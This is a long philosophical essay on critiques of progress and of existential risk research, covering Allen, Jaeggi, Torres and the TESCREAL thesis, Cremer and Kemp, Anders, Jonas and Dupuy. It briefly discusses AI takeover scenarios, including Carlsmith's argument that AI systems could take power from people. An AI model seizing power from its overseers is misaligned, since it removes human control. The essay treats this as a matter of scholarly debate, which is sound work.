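A claim can be useful to an empire and still be true, so this history alone doesn't refute the record. Allen's stronger point is that the argument is circular, because it uses modern European standards to show that Europe has advanced and then uses that advance to justify the standards.

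It is harder to say whether progress can remain a goal without the claim that it has happened in the past. If abolishing slavery somewhere today would be progress, it was surely progress in the nineteenth century too. Allen can accept such judgements as long as they are about particular changes and the people who make them admit that the standards are their own. She rejects using them to rank whole societies or to support a story about history in general.

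Rahel Jaeggi defends more of the idea in *Progress and Regression* (published in German in 2023). She thinks of progress as a way of learning from failure. Societies run into problems, often caused by their own earlier solutions, and they make progress when they respond in a way that leaves them better able to deal with the next problem. They regress when they can no longer learn. On her account, we judge a change by what went wrong before and how people dealt with it, so we don't need a final state to measure it against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions both Allen and Jaeggi as philosophers who have used Adorno's ideas to develop a non-Hegelian account of historical progress.

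The difficulty is deciding what counts as a problem. Plantation owners had a shortage of labour, and slavery solved it for them. Jaeggi can answer that a society which ignores what enslaved people know about slavery has blocked its own learning. That is a good answer, but it assumes that their experience ought to count, and Allen would ask where that standard comes from.

Jaeggi's account also separates progress from technology more clearly than Bostrom's does. A society whose technology stayed the same for a million years could keep learning how to live together, so its plateau need not be a regression. But nobody would be left to learn from extinction, which is why Bostrom has long insisted that we can't handle existential risks by trial and error. Any lessons from failure have to come from smaller disasters and near misses, such as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

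### False, harmful or unproven?

The critics do refute one belief about progress, that growing knowledge always makes people more humane. A single counterexample is enough to refute it, and a state with excellent chemists, railways and civil servants used them for genocide.

Critical theorists need a stronger objection to progress than the claim that life hasn't improved on balance, since people have eradicated smallpox and Adorno himself counted protection against epidemics as a real gain. Benjamin's deeper objection is to weighing gains against losses at all. He says that every cultural treasure is also "a document of barbarism" because it depended on the toil of people whom nobody remembers. Their descendants' good health does nothing for them. Someone who adds up well-being across generations can accept that later gains outweigh the suffering of those workers, but Benjamin can't accept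 this. Historical statistics won't settle the disagreement, because it is about value. His objection also applies to any calculation that weighs present losses against enormous numbers of future lives.

The forecast that technology will keep solving our problems has been neither proved nor refuted, but Agar and colleagues argue that we should trust it less because we remember the promises that came true and forget the others. In the early 1970s, cancer researchers expected new chemotherapies to defeat the disease within five years. Fifty years later, according to Agar and colleagues, the treatments had barely reduced overall cancer mortality. Forgetting such disappointments makes the next breakthrough look more certain than it is. This is a reason to be less confident that the breakthrough will come, but not to assume that it won't.

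People may work harder for a better future if they think it is possible, but they may not bother if they think it is guaranteed. Agar and colleagues worry that hopes of a technological fix draw attention away from changes people could make now, as when we look forward to laboratory-grown meat instead of eating less meat. The same could happen with existential risk if governments put off reducing their nuclear arsenals or tightening laboratory safety because they expect later inventions to remove the danger.

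## What do social critics find wrong with existential risk research?

Benjamin, Adorno and Heidegger died before existential risk research had a name, but more recent critics in philosophy, literary studies, Indigenous studies and AI ethics have written about the field itself. Some think its warnings are false. More often, critics object to whom researchers mean by "humanity", or to what governments might do in humanity's name.

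### Who counts as humanity?

Højme imagines that an asteroid will hit the Earth in six months and that humanity can survive only by sending spacecraft to start a colony elsewhere. Humanity would survive, but nearly everyone would die because the spacecraft wouldn't have room for them. Højme expects the seats to go to the rich, the powerful and the well connected, and points out that Cold War governments planned to save royalty, officials and generals first.

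The example shows that humanity's survival may do little for any particular person. Højme borrows the philosopher Judith Butler's idea of a "grievable" life, one that would count as a loss if it ended. In Butler's account, people who can't be sure of food or shelter, and who have no institution to help them in a crisis, become ungrievable. Højme thinks Bostrom's concern for all intelligent life overlooks these people, because a calculation that includes enormous future populations will nearly always favour the species over the people now alive.

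Part of this criticism is exaggerated. Højme says that on Parfit's view extinction is infinitely worse than the death of almost everyone, so preventing it should take priority over everything else. Parfit said only that the difference was very large, and other considerations can outweigh a large difference. The asteroid example is also a better argument against evacuation than against protecting humanity, because deflecting the asteroid would save the people without seats too.

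In a 2020 article on "the end of the world", Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury argue that much of the writing on this subject treats the survival of white, Western, industrial society as the survival of humanity. They contrast this writing with futures imagined by Black and Indigenous writers and other writers of colour, in which the end of that society's dominance could make room for other ways of living.

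The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte made a related point in 2018. People fear that climate catastrophe will bring vanishing species, ruined economies, forced relocation and the loss of whole cultures, but many Indigenous peoples have already lived through all of this under colonial rule. In 1838, for example, armed volunteers marched more than 800 Potawatomi from Indiana to Kansas, and about forty died on the way. Whyte suggests that his ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia.

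The history Whyte describes is a reason to doubt that catastrophe always lies in the future, or that protecting humanity means protecting today's social order. It doesn't justify ignoring a threat to the whole species, such as a deadly enough pandemic, because the Potawatomi and others who have survived the destruction of one world have as much to lose from extinction as anyone else. One could also apply Bostrom's concept to a single people, which can permanently lose most of its potential while humanity as a whole does not.

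Reducing a danger that everyone shares can harm some people more than others. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, as part of an arms programme that it defended as a way to prevent war. The islanders would have benefited from peace like everyone else, but they were also exposed to fallout from the tests.

### The three critiques in *Calamity Theory*

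Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who work in the environmental humanities, published *Calamity Theory: Three Critiques of Existential Risk* in 2021. One of their critiques is about what the field wants to save. In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, a Good Robot interview about the book, they object that Bostrom places value in "Earth-originating intelligent life" but has a narrow, scientific idea of intelligence. They ask why superintelligence couldn't mean caring for the planet and for each other. They also find it ironic that superintelligence is both the future Bostrom hopes for and the danger he fears most.

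This isn't contradictory, since a patient can hope for an operation and also fear that it will go wrong. Broadening the definition of intelligence doesn't make anyone safer, because a system that is very good at planning and hacking is dangerous even if we decide that true intelligence includes kindness.

Their point about animals is stronger. They say the field rarely discusses animal extinctions, although these are our best evidence of how extinction happens. They also cite the Indigenous writer Winona LaDuke, who connects the disappearance of animals with the oppression of people. The slaughter of the American bison in the 19th century is a good example, since it destroyed the main food supply of the Great Plains peoples.

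Another critique, from Schuster and Woods, is that the field can't think historically when it speculates about the future, and that it treats genocides as less important than extinction. Bostrom does call genocide "local" in his original grid of risks. Kerry Mackereth, one of the interviewers, adds that people still don't think of famines under the British Empire as existential risks to the groups that suffered them.

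"Local" describes a disaster's reach, and someone can call a genocide local and still believe that genocide is among the worst things people do. But ranking disasters by scope can still affect where money and attention go. History could also improve the forecasts, since past famines, epidemics and conquests show how societies fail and who suffers first. But no past disaster killed everybody, so anyone who studies human extinction has to speculate to some extent.

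In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical overview of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) says that forecasts of superintelligence are worthless as a guide to policy because its arrival would be a unique event, so nobody can check a prediction about it against earlier cases. Grba is right that such predictions are hard to calibrate. But a poorly calibrated estimate can be too low as well as too high, so the difficulty doesn't show that we can safely ignore the risk.

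The remaining critique is about the word "existential". In the chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods (2021) report finding no interview or essay from the field that discusses what the word means. They want researchers to learn from existentialism, the tradition that starts from the experience of people who have bodies and know they will die. Nietzsche, for instance, told a fable about clever animals who invented knowledge on a distant star and soon died out, after which "nothing will have happened", but he still thought life was worth affirming. Heidegger argued that caring about ourselves and the world is part of what we are, and Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon examined how sex and race shape people's experience of having a body and being mortal.

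The word "existential" is little reason to expect risk researchers to discuss existentialism, since logicians also use it when they call "there is" the existential quantifier. But existentialists do disagree with Bostrom about value. He treats mortality as a problem that technology might solve, whereas they think our limited time is part of what gives our choices meaning. If the existentialists are right, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is less valuable than Bostrom supposes.

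Schuster and Woods go further and say that reducing existential risk makes sense only when we confront concrete suffering, such as that caused by colonialism, racism or poverty. This claim is too strong, because an asteroid is dangerous before it has hurt anyone. They admit that existential philosophy won't stop catastrophes by itself. They also credit technology, alongside care for other people, with making recent catastrophes survivable, so they are not against every kind of technological progress.

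### An early critic of transhumanist progress

Émile Torres, who later wrote the history of the field with Beard, attacked the transhumanist idea of progress in a 2009 paper under the name Verdoux. *Rational Capitulationism* (Torres, 2009) summarises that paper's three arguments.

The anthropological argument is that well-being has not consistently improved as technology has. Torres says that people before farming were relatively healthy, equal and unhurried, and cites the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society".

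Torres also thinks historians give technology too much credit for solving problems that earlier technology caused. Industry pollutes drinking water, so engineers design filters, and we call the filters progress. Our ancestors didn't need filters because their water had no industrial toxins.

The last argument starts from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which suggests that the number of ways civilization could end has risen from about one to about 23 since the Second World War. Torres extrapolates this increase to an "existential risk singularity", a point at which there are so many risks that humanity is virtually certain to destroy itself.

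The picture of healthy hunter-gatherers leaves out high child mortality. Brennan notes in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that for most of history only about half of children lived to 15, whereas 96% do now. This doesn't refute the claim that early societies were more equal or had more leisure. The argument about filters works for industrial pollution but not for smallpox vaccines or antibiotics, unless we blame every epidemic on farming and cities. The figure of 23 depends on how the list is divided, and would rise if its author split "nuclear war" into three kinds. Torres admits in a note to focusing on new dangers and neglecting new defences, which might grow just as fast.

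Torres rejected progress but, surprisingly, still tentatively endorsed transhumanism, because giving up whole fields of technology seemed impossible and redesigning ourselves seemed the least bad way to survive. Anyone who says that transhumanism, concern about existential risk and belief in progress always go together has to explain how Torres held the first two without the third.

### The TESCREAL thesis

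Torres has since turned against transhumanism and longtermism. Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs common in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope for posthuman minds and the settlement of space, while singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. "Rationalism" here refers to an online community that tries to reason better.

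DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, come from the 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread among those building AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They think talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid accountability.

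Grba cites an email that Bostrom sent to an extropian mailing list in 1996, which used a racial slur and claimed that white people were more intelligent than black people. Bostrom apologised for it in 2023, though Grba complains that he didn't withdraw the claim about intelligence. Grba's other example is Bostrom's 2002 paper, which lists "dysgenic pressures" among the existential risks, meaning the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children. Eugenicists had the same fear in the 1920s. Bostrom thought the process too slow to matter much.

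Critics of the thesis accept that the movements overlap but object to treating them as one ideology. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think AI will shape the future and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan thinks the label is useful for pointing out these shared assumptions but misleading when people use it to infer that someone who worries about AI must also want to become posthuman.

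James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh reply from the political left. They compare the thesis to a conspiracy theory because it reduces a complicated set of ideas to a single plot by Silicon Valley elites. In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they discuss what a less "bourgeois" futurism might look like. Gebru and Torres could answer that they can point out overlaps without alleging a plot. Several of the labels fit both Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

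In the Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres distinguishes human extinction from the "canonical" meaning of existential risk, the loss of a vast posthuman future. Torres sees no reason to care about losing that future, but says that of course we should care about extinction, because everyone would die a terrible death. So even a harsh critic of the field shares its concern about extinction while rejecting the technological utopia.

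Torres doubts that AGI could cause human extinction. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have suggested that it could use tiny self-replicating machines to attack everyone at once, which Torres finds unbelievable. Torres also rejects the reply that a superintelligence would find methods we can't imagine, because then we couldn't say anything sensible about what it would do, including that it would kill us. Finally, Torres rejects the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction is worth worrying about, because someone could say the same about a tiny chance that your next sneeze will destroy the universe.

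This is a good objection to those stories, but a weaker one to Carlsmith's argument, which requires AI systems to take power from people but not to kill them all with a new weapon. Brennan adds that people who have organised their lives around AI risk generally don't think the probability is tiny.

Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts, and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". That is mostly true of AI and extinction, but some choices also depend on philosophy. Torres quotes Yudkowsky's answer when asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky wanted enough survivors to repopulate the Earth, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Someone who cares only about people now alive would find a war that left so few survivors nearly as bad as extinction, even if they agreed with Yudkowsky about every fact.

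### When origins matter

Even if existential risk research grew out of eugenics, that would not make it any less likely that someone could engineer a deadly virus. Dismissing a warning about such a virus merely because of its origins would be the genetic fallacy.

*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology* replies to the thesis using its own method, tracing what Gebru and Torres write about utopian fantasies back to early and mid-20th-century Christian debates about whether people could build God's kingdom on Earth. Even if this history is correct, it is just as irrelevant to whether Gebru and Torres are right.

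The critics also claim that discriminatory attitudes are widespread among people building AI today. If this is true, it matters whatever those people's predecessors believed. But the claim needs evidence about today's engineers and systems, and the history of their ideas only suggests where to look for it.

The field's origins can also explain which risks people study. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy had granted about $196 million for potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by December 2021. The foundation is funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in technology, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

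The donors may simply have judged AI to be the greater danger, and later events have made that judgement look better than it did in 2021. But it was the judgement of a few people who knew a lot about computers. Asking who chose the questions is not the genetic fallacy, because if donors like these choose most of them, researchers could answer each one correctly and the field could still have a distorted picture of the dangers as a whole.

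### Political effects

Critics have used Habermas's theory of communication to judge warnings that AGI is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could cause extinction. Habermas thought that someone honestly trying to reach agreement claims that their statement is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by norms people could justify to one another. If one of these claims fails, the speaker may only be acting strategically. The critics examine selected cases, including a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a speech to the United Nations that year by Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister. They don't have a systematic sample, and they acknowledge that they can't know what anyone is thinking.

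The critics think the warnings fail on all three counts. On truth, they argue that intelligence belongs to living people with bodies who share a world, so the idea of a machine surpassing human intelligence makes no sense. Even if they are right about understanding, that doesn't settle what machines can do. AI systems have recently solved famous mathematical problems, whether or not they understood them. The critics also accept that people could create an existential risk by putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, which wouldn't require the AI to understand anything.

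Some critics doubt that AI companies are sincere about extinction risk. They point out that Sam Altman has warned of extinction while running a company whose goal is to build AGI, and that OpenAI lobbied to weaken Europe's AI law. Grba similarly suspects that big companies raise the alarm so that governments will license only them. This is a good reason to distrust the policies these companies propose. But companies can exaggerate a real risk, and commercial interest doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio want a ban on superintelligence.

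Their complaint about norms is that the warnings reflect Western priorities and draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. Truthdig describes how Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour sorting through violent and abusive text for OpenAI, and how the work traumatised some of them. These workers deserved better treatment whether or not AI threatens humanity.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare the futures that three sides in the debate imagine. They analysed one text from each side: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded; Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and DAIR's research philosophy. They asked what future each side hopes for or fears, whose interests and values it puts first, what role it gives science, and how much control it thinks people have.

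Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem and that regulation stands in the way. DAIR wants communities to decide what researchers build, and to be free to refuse harmful systems. MIRI thinks further progress in AI is likely to end in catastrophe and wants an international "off switch" to halt it. MIRI's position is hard to reconcile with the charge that existential risk research is a form of techno-optimism. The charge still has some merit, because a person can fear the next step in AI and also hope for a high-technology future, as Yudkowsky's remark about the stars shows. But this optimism is about what humanity might eventually achieve, and it accompanies an extremely pessimistic forecast for AI.

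Oldenburg and Papyshev also call all three texts deterministic, because each presents a single future as inevitable unless people adopt its remedy. They use the word too loosely, since a passenger who shouts that the car will hit a wall unless the driver brakes doesn't think the crash is inevitable. If MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR are all determinists, the label also doesn't distinguish existential risk research from the other positions. Three texts can show how these positions differ but not how common they are, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

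Cremer and Kemp are more concerned about who makes the decisions. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp object that such a small group should not decide which risks everyone must take.

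These figures show that few people share the whole techno-utopian outlook, but not that few want to prevent extinction, since someone can want that without being a utilitarian or a transhumanist. Cremer and Kemp agree that an unpopular view may be correct, but they argue that it is risky to rely on only one moral view when nobody knows which is right.

Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments will use existential risk to justify emergency powers, a tendency they call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and parts of it became the basis for mass surveillance. The threat of nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more emergency provisions were associated with more deaths, even after accounting for the severity of the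 disaster. This doesn't prove the provisions caused the deaths, since badly governed countries may have both more emergency rule and worse rescue services.

They find the same danger in Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. It describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials who see something suspicious can send drones or police. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance on this scale could lead to tyranny. Cremer and Kemp reply that a government could borrow the proposal and ignore his caveats.

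Opponents of a technology also face a version of this problem. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and asks how anyone could enforce it without at least the threat of force. Still, inspecting a few dozen data centres would threaten ordinary freedoms much less than watching everyone who might build a weapon at home.

### Which critiques could change an estimate?

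Forecasters should lower their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI if Torres is right that AGI has no realistic way to kill everyone, or if no machine could match human intelligence in the ways that matter. Grba's point about calibration would make the estimates less certain without lowering them. These critiques bear on whether claims about AI risk are true, but they give no reason to change estimates of the risk from an asteroid impact or an engineered pandemic.

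Most of the other criticisms would not change any probability estimates. Højme, Whyte, and Schuster and Woods argue for changing priorities, with more attention to who would survive a disaster, who bears the burden of preventing it and which peoples have already suffered one. Mitchell and Chaudhury object to language that makes the end of one society sound like the end of the world, and Oldenburg and Papyshev object to language that makes one future sound inevitable. Cremer and Kemp are concerned with power, and their warning about emergency powers would matter even if Ord's estimate of one in six were exactly right. The TESCREAL thesis is also mainly about power, though it criticises the language of safety as well.

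Power can still affect the estimates indirectly, because the people who make them have often read the same books, worked at the same few institutes and relied on the same donors. Ten similar answers from them are weaker evidence than ten from people who had never heard each other's arguments.

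## Who has analysed human extinction without believing in progress?

Decades before Bostrom's 2002 paper, Günther Anders and Hans Jonas warned that technology could end humanity. Jean-Pierre Dupuy published his main book on catastrophe in 2002 as well. All three distrusted the modern faith in technology. If their arguments work without that faith, fear of extinction doesn't presuppose it, whatever Bostrom's own reasons were.

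### Anders and the last age

Anders studied with Heidegger, fled Germany in 1933 and later helped to found the European movement against nuclear weapons. The historian Harold Marcuse writes in *Günther Anders* (2000) that Anders turned to cultural criticism after Adorno rejected the thesis he needed for a university career. Brewer writes in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight* (2026) that philosophers concerned with extinction and existential risk are now rediscovering Anders.

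Anders's *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956) divides history into three chapters. In the first, all men are mortal. The second began with the Nazi death camps, and in it all men are exterminable. The third began with nuclear weapons, and in it mankind as a whole is exterminable. Before then, people died within a human world that would outlast them and might remember them. Anders thought that if everyone dies, it will be as though the past had never happened. This is an exaggeration, since the dead will still have lived, but it gives anyone who cares about what earlier generations did a reason to fear extinction, however good or bad the future would have been.

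In February 1959 Anders taught a seminar in Berlin and left the students his "Theses for the Atomic Age" to discuss. *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (2019) reprints the theses in Spanish. In them, Anders calls the period since Hiroshima the last age, however long it lasts. He argues that only extinction could end humanity's ability to destroy itself, so people can only keep postponing the end.

In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders (1957) imagines that governments have stopped testing and making bombs and have destroyed every one. People would still know how to build them, and nobody can destroy a blueprint for good. Getting rid of the bomb is therefore impossible, so the goal has to be never to use it, "although there will be no day on which we couldn't use it". Bostrom made a similar point sixty years later with his urn, where each ball is an invention and nobody can put one back.

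A danger can be permanent without being large, though. Ord's existential security only requires the risk to keep falling fast enough, and Anders's theses don't rule that out. Anders was also too sure that nuclear weapons could kill everyone. Thorstad and others doubt that they could, but Anders's reasoning about blueprints would apply just as well to an engineered virus that could kill everyone.

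Anders's best-known idea, the Promethean gap, explains why people aren't more frightened. Named after the Titan who gave humans fire, it is the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. Anders thought that we are inverted utopians, because we can't imagine what we produce, whereas ordinary utopians can't produce what they imagine. In *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, Dawsey (2026) lists three related gaps that Anders described: between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between machines and the human body.

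Anders believed this makes mass killing easier. Someone can repent of one murder and perhaps picture ten, but a hundred thousand deaths are too many to feel anything about, and pressing a button is less upsetting than killing one person by hand. Division of labour also makes it easier, because each worker can do a small job conscientiously without seeing what the jobs add up to. Anders's remedy was to practise imagining the results and to have "the courage to be afraid". He wanted this fear to make people protest in the streets rather than hide.

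He also thought that the bomb had made the idea of technical progress meaningless. Once an arsenal can kill everyone, making it more powerful achieves nothing more. The engineers of his day were working on "clean" bombs, which they improved by reducing their effects. This is a good argument against bigger bombs, but it doesn't show that weapons can't get better in other ways. An arsenal that is half as likely to go off by accident is an improvement, even if the accident would be just as deadly.

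Dawsey objects from the left that Anders blames human nature for what capitalism does. If nobody can imagine the effects of technology, it hardly matters who owns it or profits from it. Anders did write that it would be absurd to separate a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. But he also saw the danger in blaming everybody. In a passage that the editors of the Spanish *Tesis* quote, he calls the phrase "suicide of humanity" an excellent alibi for the people who make and control the bomb.

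### Jonas and the priority of bad forecasts

Jonas, another of Heidegger's students, thought that modern technology had outgrown traditional ethics. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* praising human cleverness. The people in it plough the earth, net fish and tame horses, but they do no lasting harm to the land or the sea. Moral rules could therefore be limited to neighbours and the near future. The effects of modern technology accumulate, spread across the planet and may be irreversible, so Jonas proposed a new imperative to act only in ways that are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

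Jonas didn't think he could derive a duty to keep humanity going from Kant, who asked whether everyone could follow a rule without contradiction. Humanity could enjoy itself now and die out later without contradiction. Jonas didn't base the duty on happiness either, since he held that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness, and even if immorality outweighed morality. On Greaves's definition, by contrast, extinction is a catastrophe only if the future would have been worth having.

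Jonas's duty therefore doesn't require the future to be better than the present, or even good. It requires another foundation, which he thought had to be metaphysical. He admitted in the essay that he got stuck at this point, because modern science had eroded the idea of a norm. He doesn't explain there why a miserable humanity should go on forever.

Hans Jonas published his main book on the subject, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in German in 1979. He argues that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, the bad one should take priority over the good one. He reasons that evolution makes small changes and can tolerate many mistakes, whereas technology makes large changes quickly, and people find it hard to correct a development once it has gathered momentum. He also recommends a "heuristics of fear", imagining what we could lose in order to find out what we value. Commentators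 often trace the precautionary principle to his work, a connection that Bertrand (2019) explores in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*.

Along with the rule about forecasts, Jonas writes that the "existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be a stake in a gamble (quoted in *technology philosophy and faith*, Claremont Review of Books). He is more lenient towards gambles that might avert a great evil than towards gambles for improvement.

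This is very different from multiplying value by probability. Suppose that the future is worth 100 as things stand, and that a new technology would raise this to 120 but has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity. Its expected value is

0.999 × 120 ≈ 119.9,

so someone who relies on expected value would accept it, and would go on accepting it until the risk reached one in six. Jonas would refuse. If success were worth 12,000 instead of 120, the gamble would look irresistible to the first person, but Jonas would still refuse, because no improvement is large enough to justify staking everything. His rule therefore blocks the sort of bargain in which people accept a 97% risk of extinction for the sake of living 1,400 years.

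Jonas also rejected the idea that humanity has a goal to reach. He wrote his book in reply to *The Principle of Hope*, in which the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch treats human beings as unfinished creatures who will become genuinely human in a better society. Jonas thought that genuine human beings had always existed, with all their faults, and that a society of technological plenty would put too much strain on the Earth. Berdinesen (2023), in a commentary also called *The Imperative of Responsibility*, summarises Jonas as claiming that technology's promises have turned into a threat.

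In the 1972 essay, Jonas describes a "utopian" drift in technology, in which ordinary decisions add up to enormous changes in nature and in human beings without anyone planning a utopia. He argues that choosing well between such futures would take more wisdom than anyone has, and that our ignorance is therefore a reason for restraint.

### Dupuy's fated catastrophe

The French philosopher Dupuy shares Jonas's suspicion of technological ambition. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he argues that the "Promethean humanism" behind the modern world's dynamism also endangers its future. He worries that even taking responsibility for the danger may make us more arrogant, because we start to think that it is up to us to save the world.

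Dupuy thinks people often fail to act because they don't believe what they know. They picture time as a path with many branches, some of which avoid the disaster, so the disaster never seems quite real. Childs notes in *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'* that Dupuy draws on the philosopher Henri Bergson. Before 1914 Bergson had thought a war with Germany both probable and impossible, and once the war came, it seemed almost ordinary. If disbelief is the problem, more research won't necessarily solve it. This is one reason Dupuy criticises the precautionary principle, a criticism Delannoy discusses in a review of the 2002 book.

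Dupuy's remedy, which he calls "projected time", is to treat the catastrophe as our fate and act against it on that basis. We imagine ourselves after the disaster, look back and ask what we could have done. The Philosophical Salon contrasts this with realistically assessing how likely the disaster is, which leaves us feeling that there is still time.

The obvious problem is that a fated catastrophe can't be prevented. Suppose a prophet says that a flood will destroy a city. If the people believe this and build a dam, the city survives and the prophecy was false. If the prophet says instead that the city is safe and they believe this, nobody builds a dam and the flood destroys it. Neither prophecy can be both believed and true. Jonah faces this problem in the Bible, and runs away because he expects the people of Nineveh to repent and God to spare them, which would make him look like a false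 prophet.

Jonas accepted that a prophet who prevents the doom he predicts will look wrong. Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, quotes Jonas's remark that people prophesy doom to prevent it, and that it would be the height of injustice to mock them afterwards because the worst didn't happen. But someone whose warning was mistaken can use the same defence.

Dupuy wants the prophecy to be true as well as useful, so he makes the fixed future slightly indeterminate. The catastrophe is part of that future but may not take place. Dupuy writes, in a line that Simmons (2016) uses as an epigraph in *Reasoning the Disaster*, that a catastrophe that doesn't occur "retains the status of a possibility", because it will always be true that it could have happened. He applies the idea to nuclear deterrence, which he thinks depends on the lasting possibility that it will fail.

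Ordinary probabilities can solve the logical problem without a new theory of time. Suppose the flood has a 50% chance of destroying the city if nobody prepares, and that people prepare in proportion to the risk they hear about. If the prophet announces a risk of q, the actual risk becomes

0.5 × (1 − q).

If the prophet announces certain destruction, the risk falls to zero. Announcing complete safety leaves it at 50%, so both forecasts are wrong. But if the prophet announces a risk of one in three, the actual risk is also one in three, so the forecast is accurate even though everybody believed it and acted on it.

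Dupuy still has a good reply. The accurate forecast leaves the city with a one-in-three chance of drowning, while the false one would have saved it. Whether he is right to prefer talk of fate depends on how people respond, because his method will do harm if they give up when they hear that disaster is certain. Anders ended his theses with nearly the opposite advice, telling readers who had lost hope to carry on as if they hadn't.

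### More power without improvement

All three philosophers need the claim that people can destroy far more than they once could, but not the claim that this growth in power has been good. Power is what people are able to do, and we can measure some of it, for instance by how many people a single order could kill. Calling its growth an improvement is a further judgement. For example, a physicist can call the hydrogen bomb a technical advance on the atomic bomb and still wish that nobody had invented either.

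Anders's and Jonas's warnings depend on the growth in power, not on that judgement. Without that growth, Anders's third chapter would never begin, and Jonas would not need to go beyond the ethics of neighbours. But Anders, like Torres in 2009, pays little attention to defences, which may also have grown.

Anders, Dupuy and Jonas rely less on forecasts of technological advance than existential risk writing about AI does. Anders needs no forecast, because the nuclear bomb already existed when he wrote. Dupuy needs to assume that people will keep heading for disaster unless something frightens them. Jonas does discuss some technologies that were still speculative in 1972, including genetic engineering and the control of ageing.

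The historical assumption is harder to remove from Anders, because he divides history into three chapters and describes a last age, which gives history a direction, as Adorno's line from the slingshot to the bomb does. But Anders thinks the age is the last because people can't unlearn how to build a weapon, not because of a law of history. He also expects no redemption at the end of it. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, he criticises communists for keeping the Christian idea that the end of the old world brings a better one.

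Jonas has a different difficulty, the word "genuine". In the 1972 essay he objects to giving schoolchildren drugs to make them learn and to calming aggressive people with electrodes, because such methods bypass the person. He also suspects a much longer life would be bad for humanity, since there is little room for children when people rarely die. If eight billion people live to 80 and their numbers stay constant, about 100 million are born each year. If they lived for 1,400 years, fewer than six million would be born each year, and only about one person in 78 would be under eighteen. Jonas thinks humanity might then lose the curiosity of people who are seeing the world for the first time.

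Bostrom hopes for this kind of medicine. Jonas's prohibition protects humanity's essence as well as its existence, so if mortality is part of that essence, a cure for ageing could be forbidden even if it were safe. That is as contestable a value as any in transhumanism. Jonas could avoid the dispute by requiring only that we keep in existence "mere candidates for a moral order", as he describes the duty at one point. People who lived for 1,400 years would surely qualify, but he would then need a separate argument against redesigning people.

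### When caution is dangerous too

None of the three offers a way to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and Anders distrusts such calculations. He complains that machines which add up profits and losses treat the end of the world as a finite loss, which a large enough profit could justify. But if the loss is infinite, we can't compare dangers by multiplying the loss by its probability. A 1% chance and a 50% chance of an infinite loss both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the smaller chance.

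This matters when every option is risky. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of dying out if it keeps an old technology and a 2% chance if it switches to a new one. The worst forecast is the same in both cases, so Jonas's priority for bad forecasts doesn't settle the choice, although the new technology is safer. Dupuy's method has a similar gap. We could treat a nuclear war, a pandemic and a hostile AI as equally fated and still not know which to work on first.

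Closing nuclear reactors out of fear can do harm if coal replaces them. A few weeks after the Chernobyl accident, Anders (1986), in *Ten theses on Chernobyl*, told a congress of doctors that they were "contemporaries of the end times". He saw no real difference between military and peaceful uses of nuclear power. But by common estimates that include Chernobyl, coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for each unit of electricity, and it also warms the climate.

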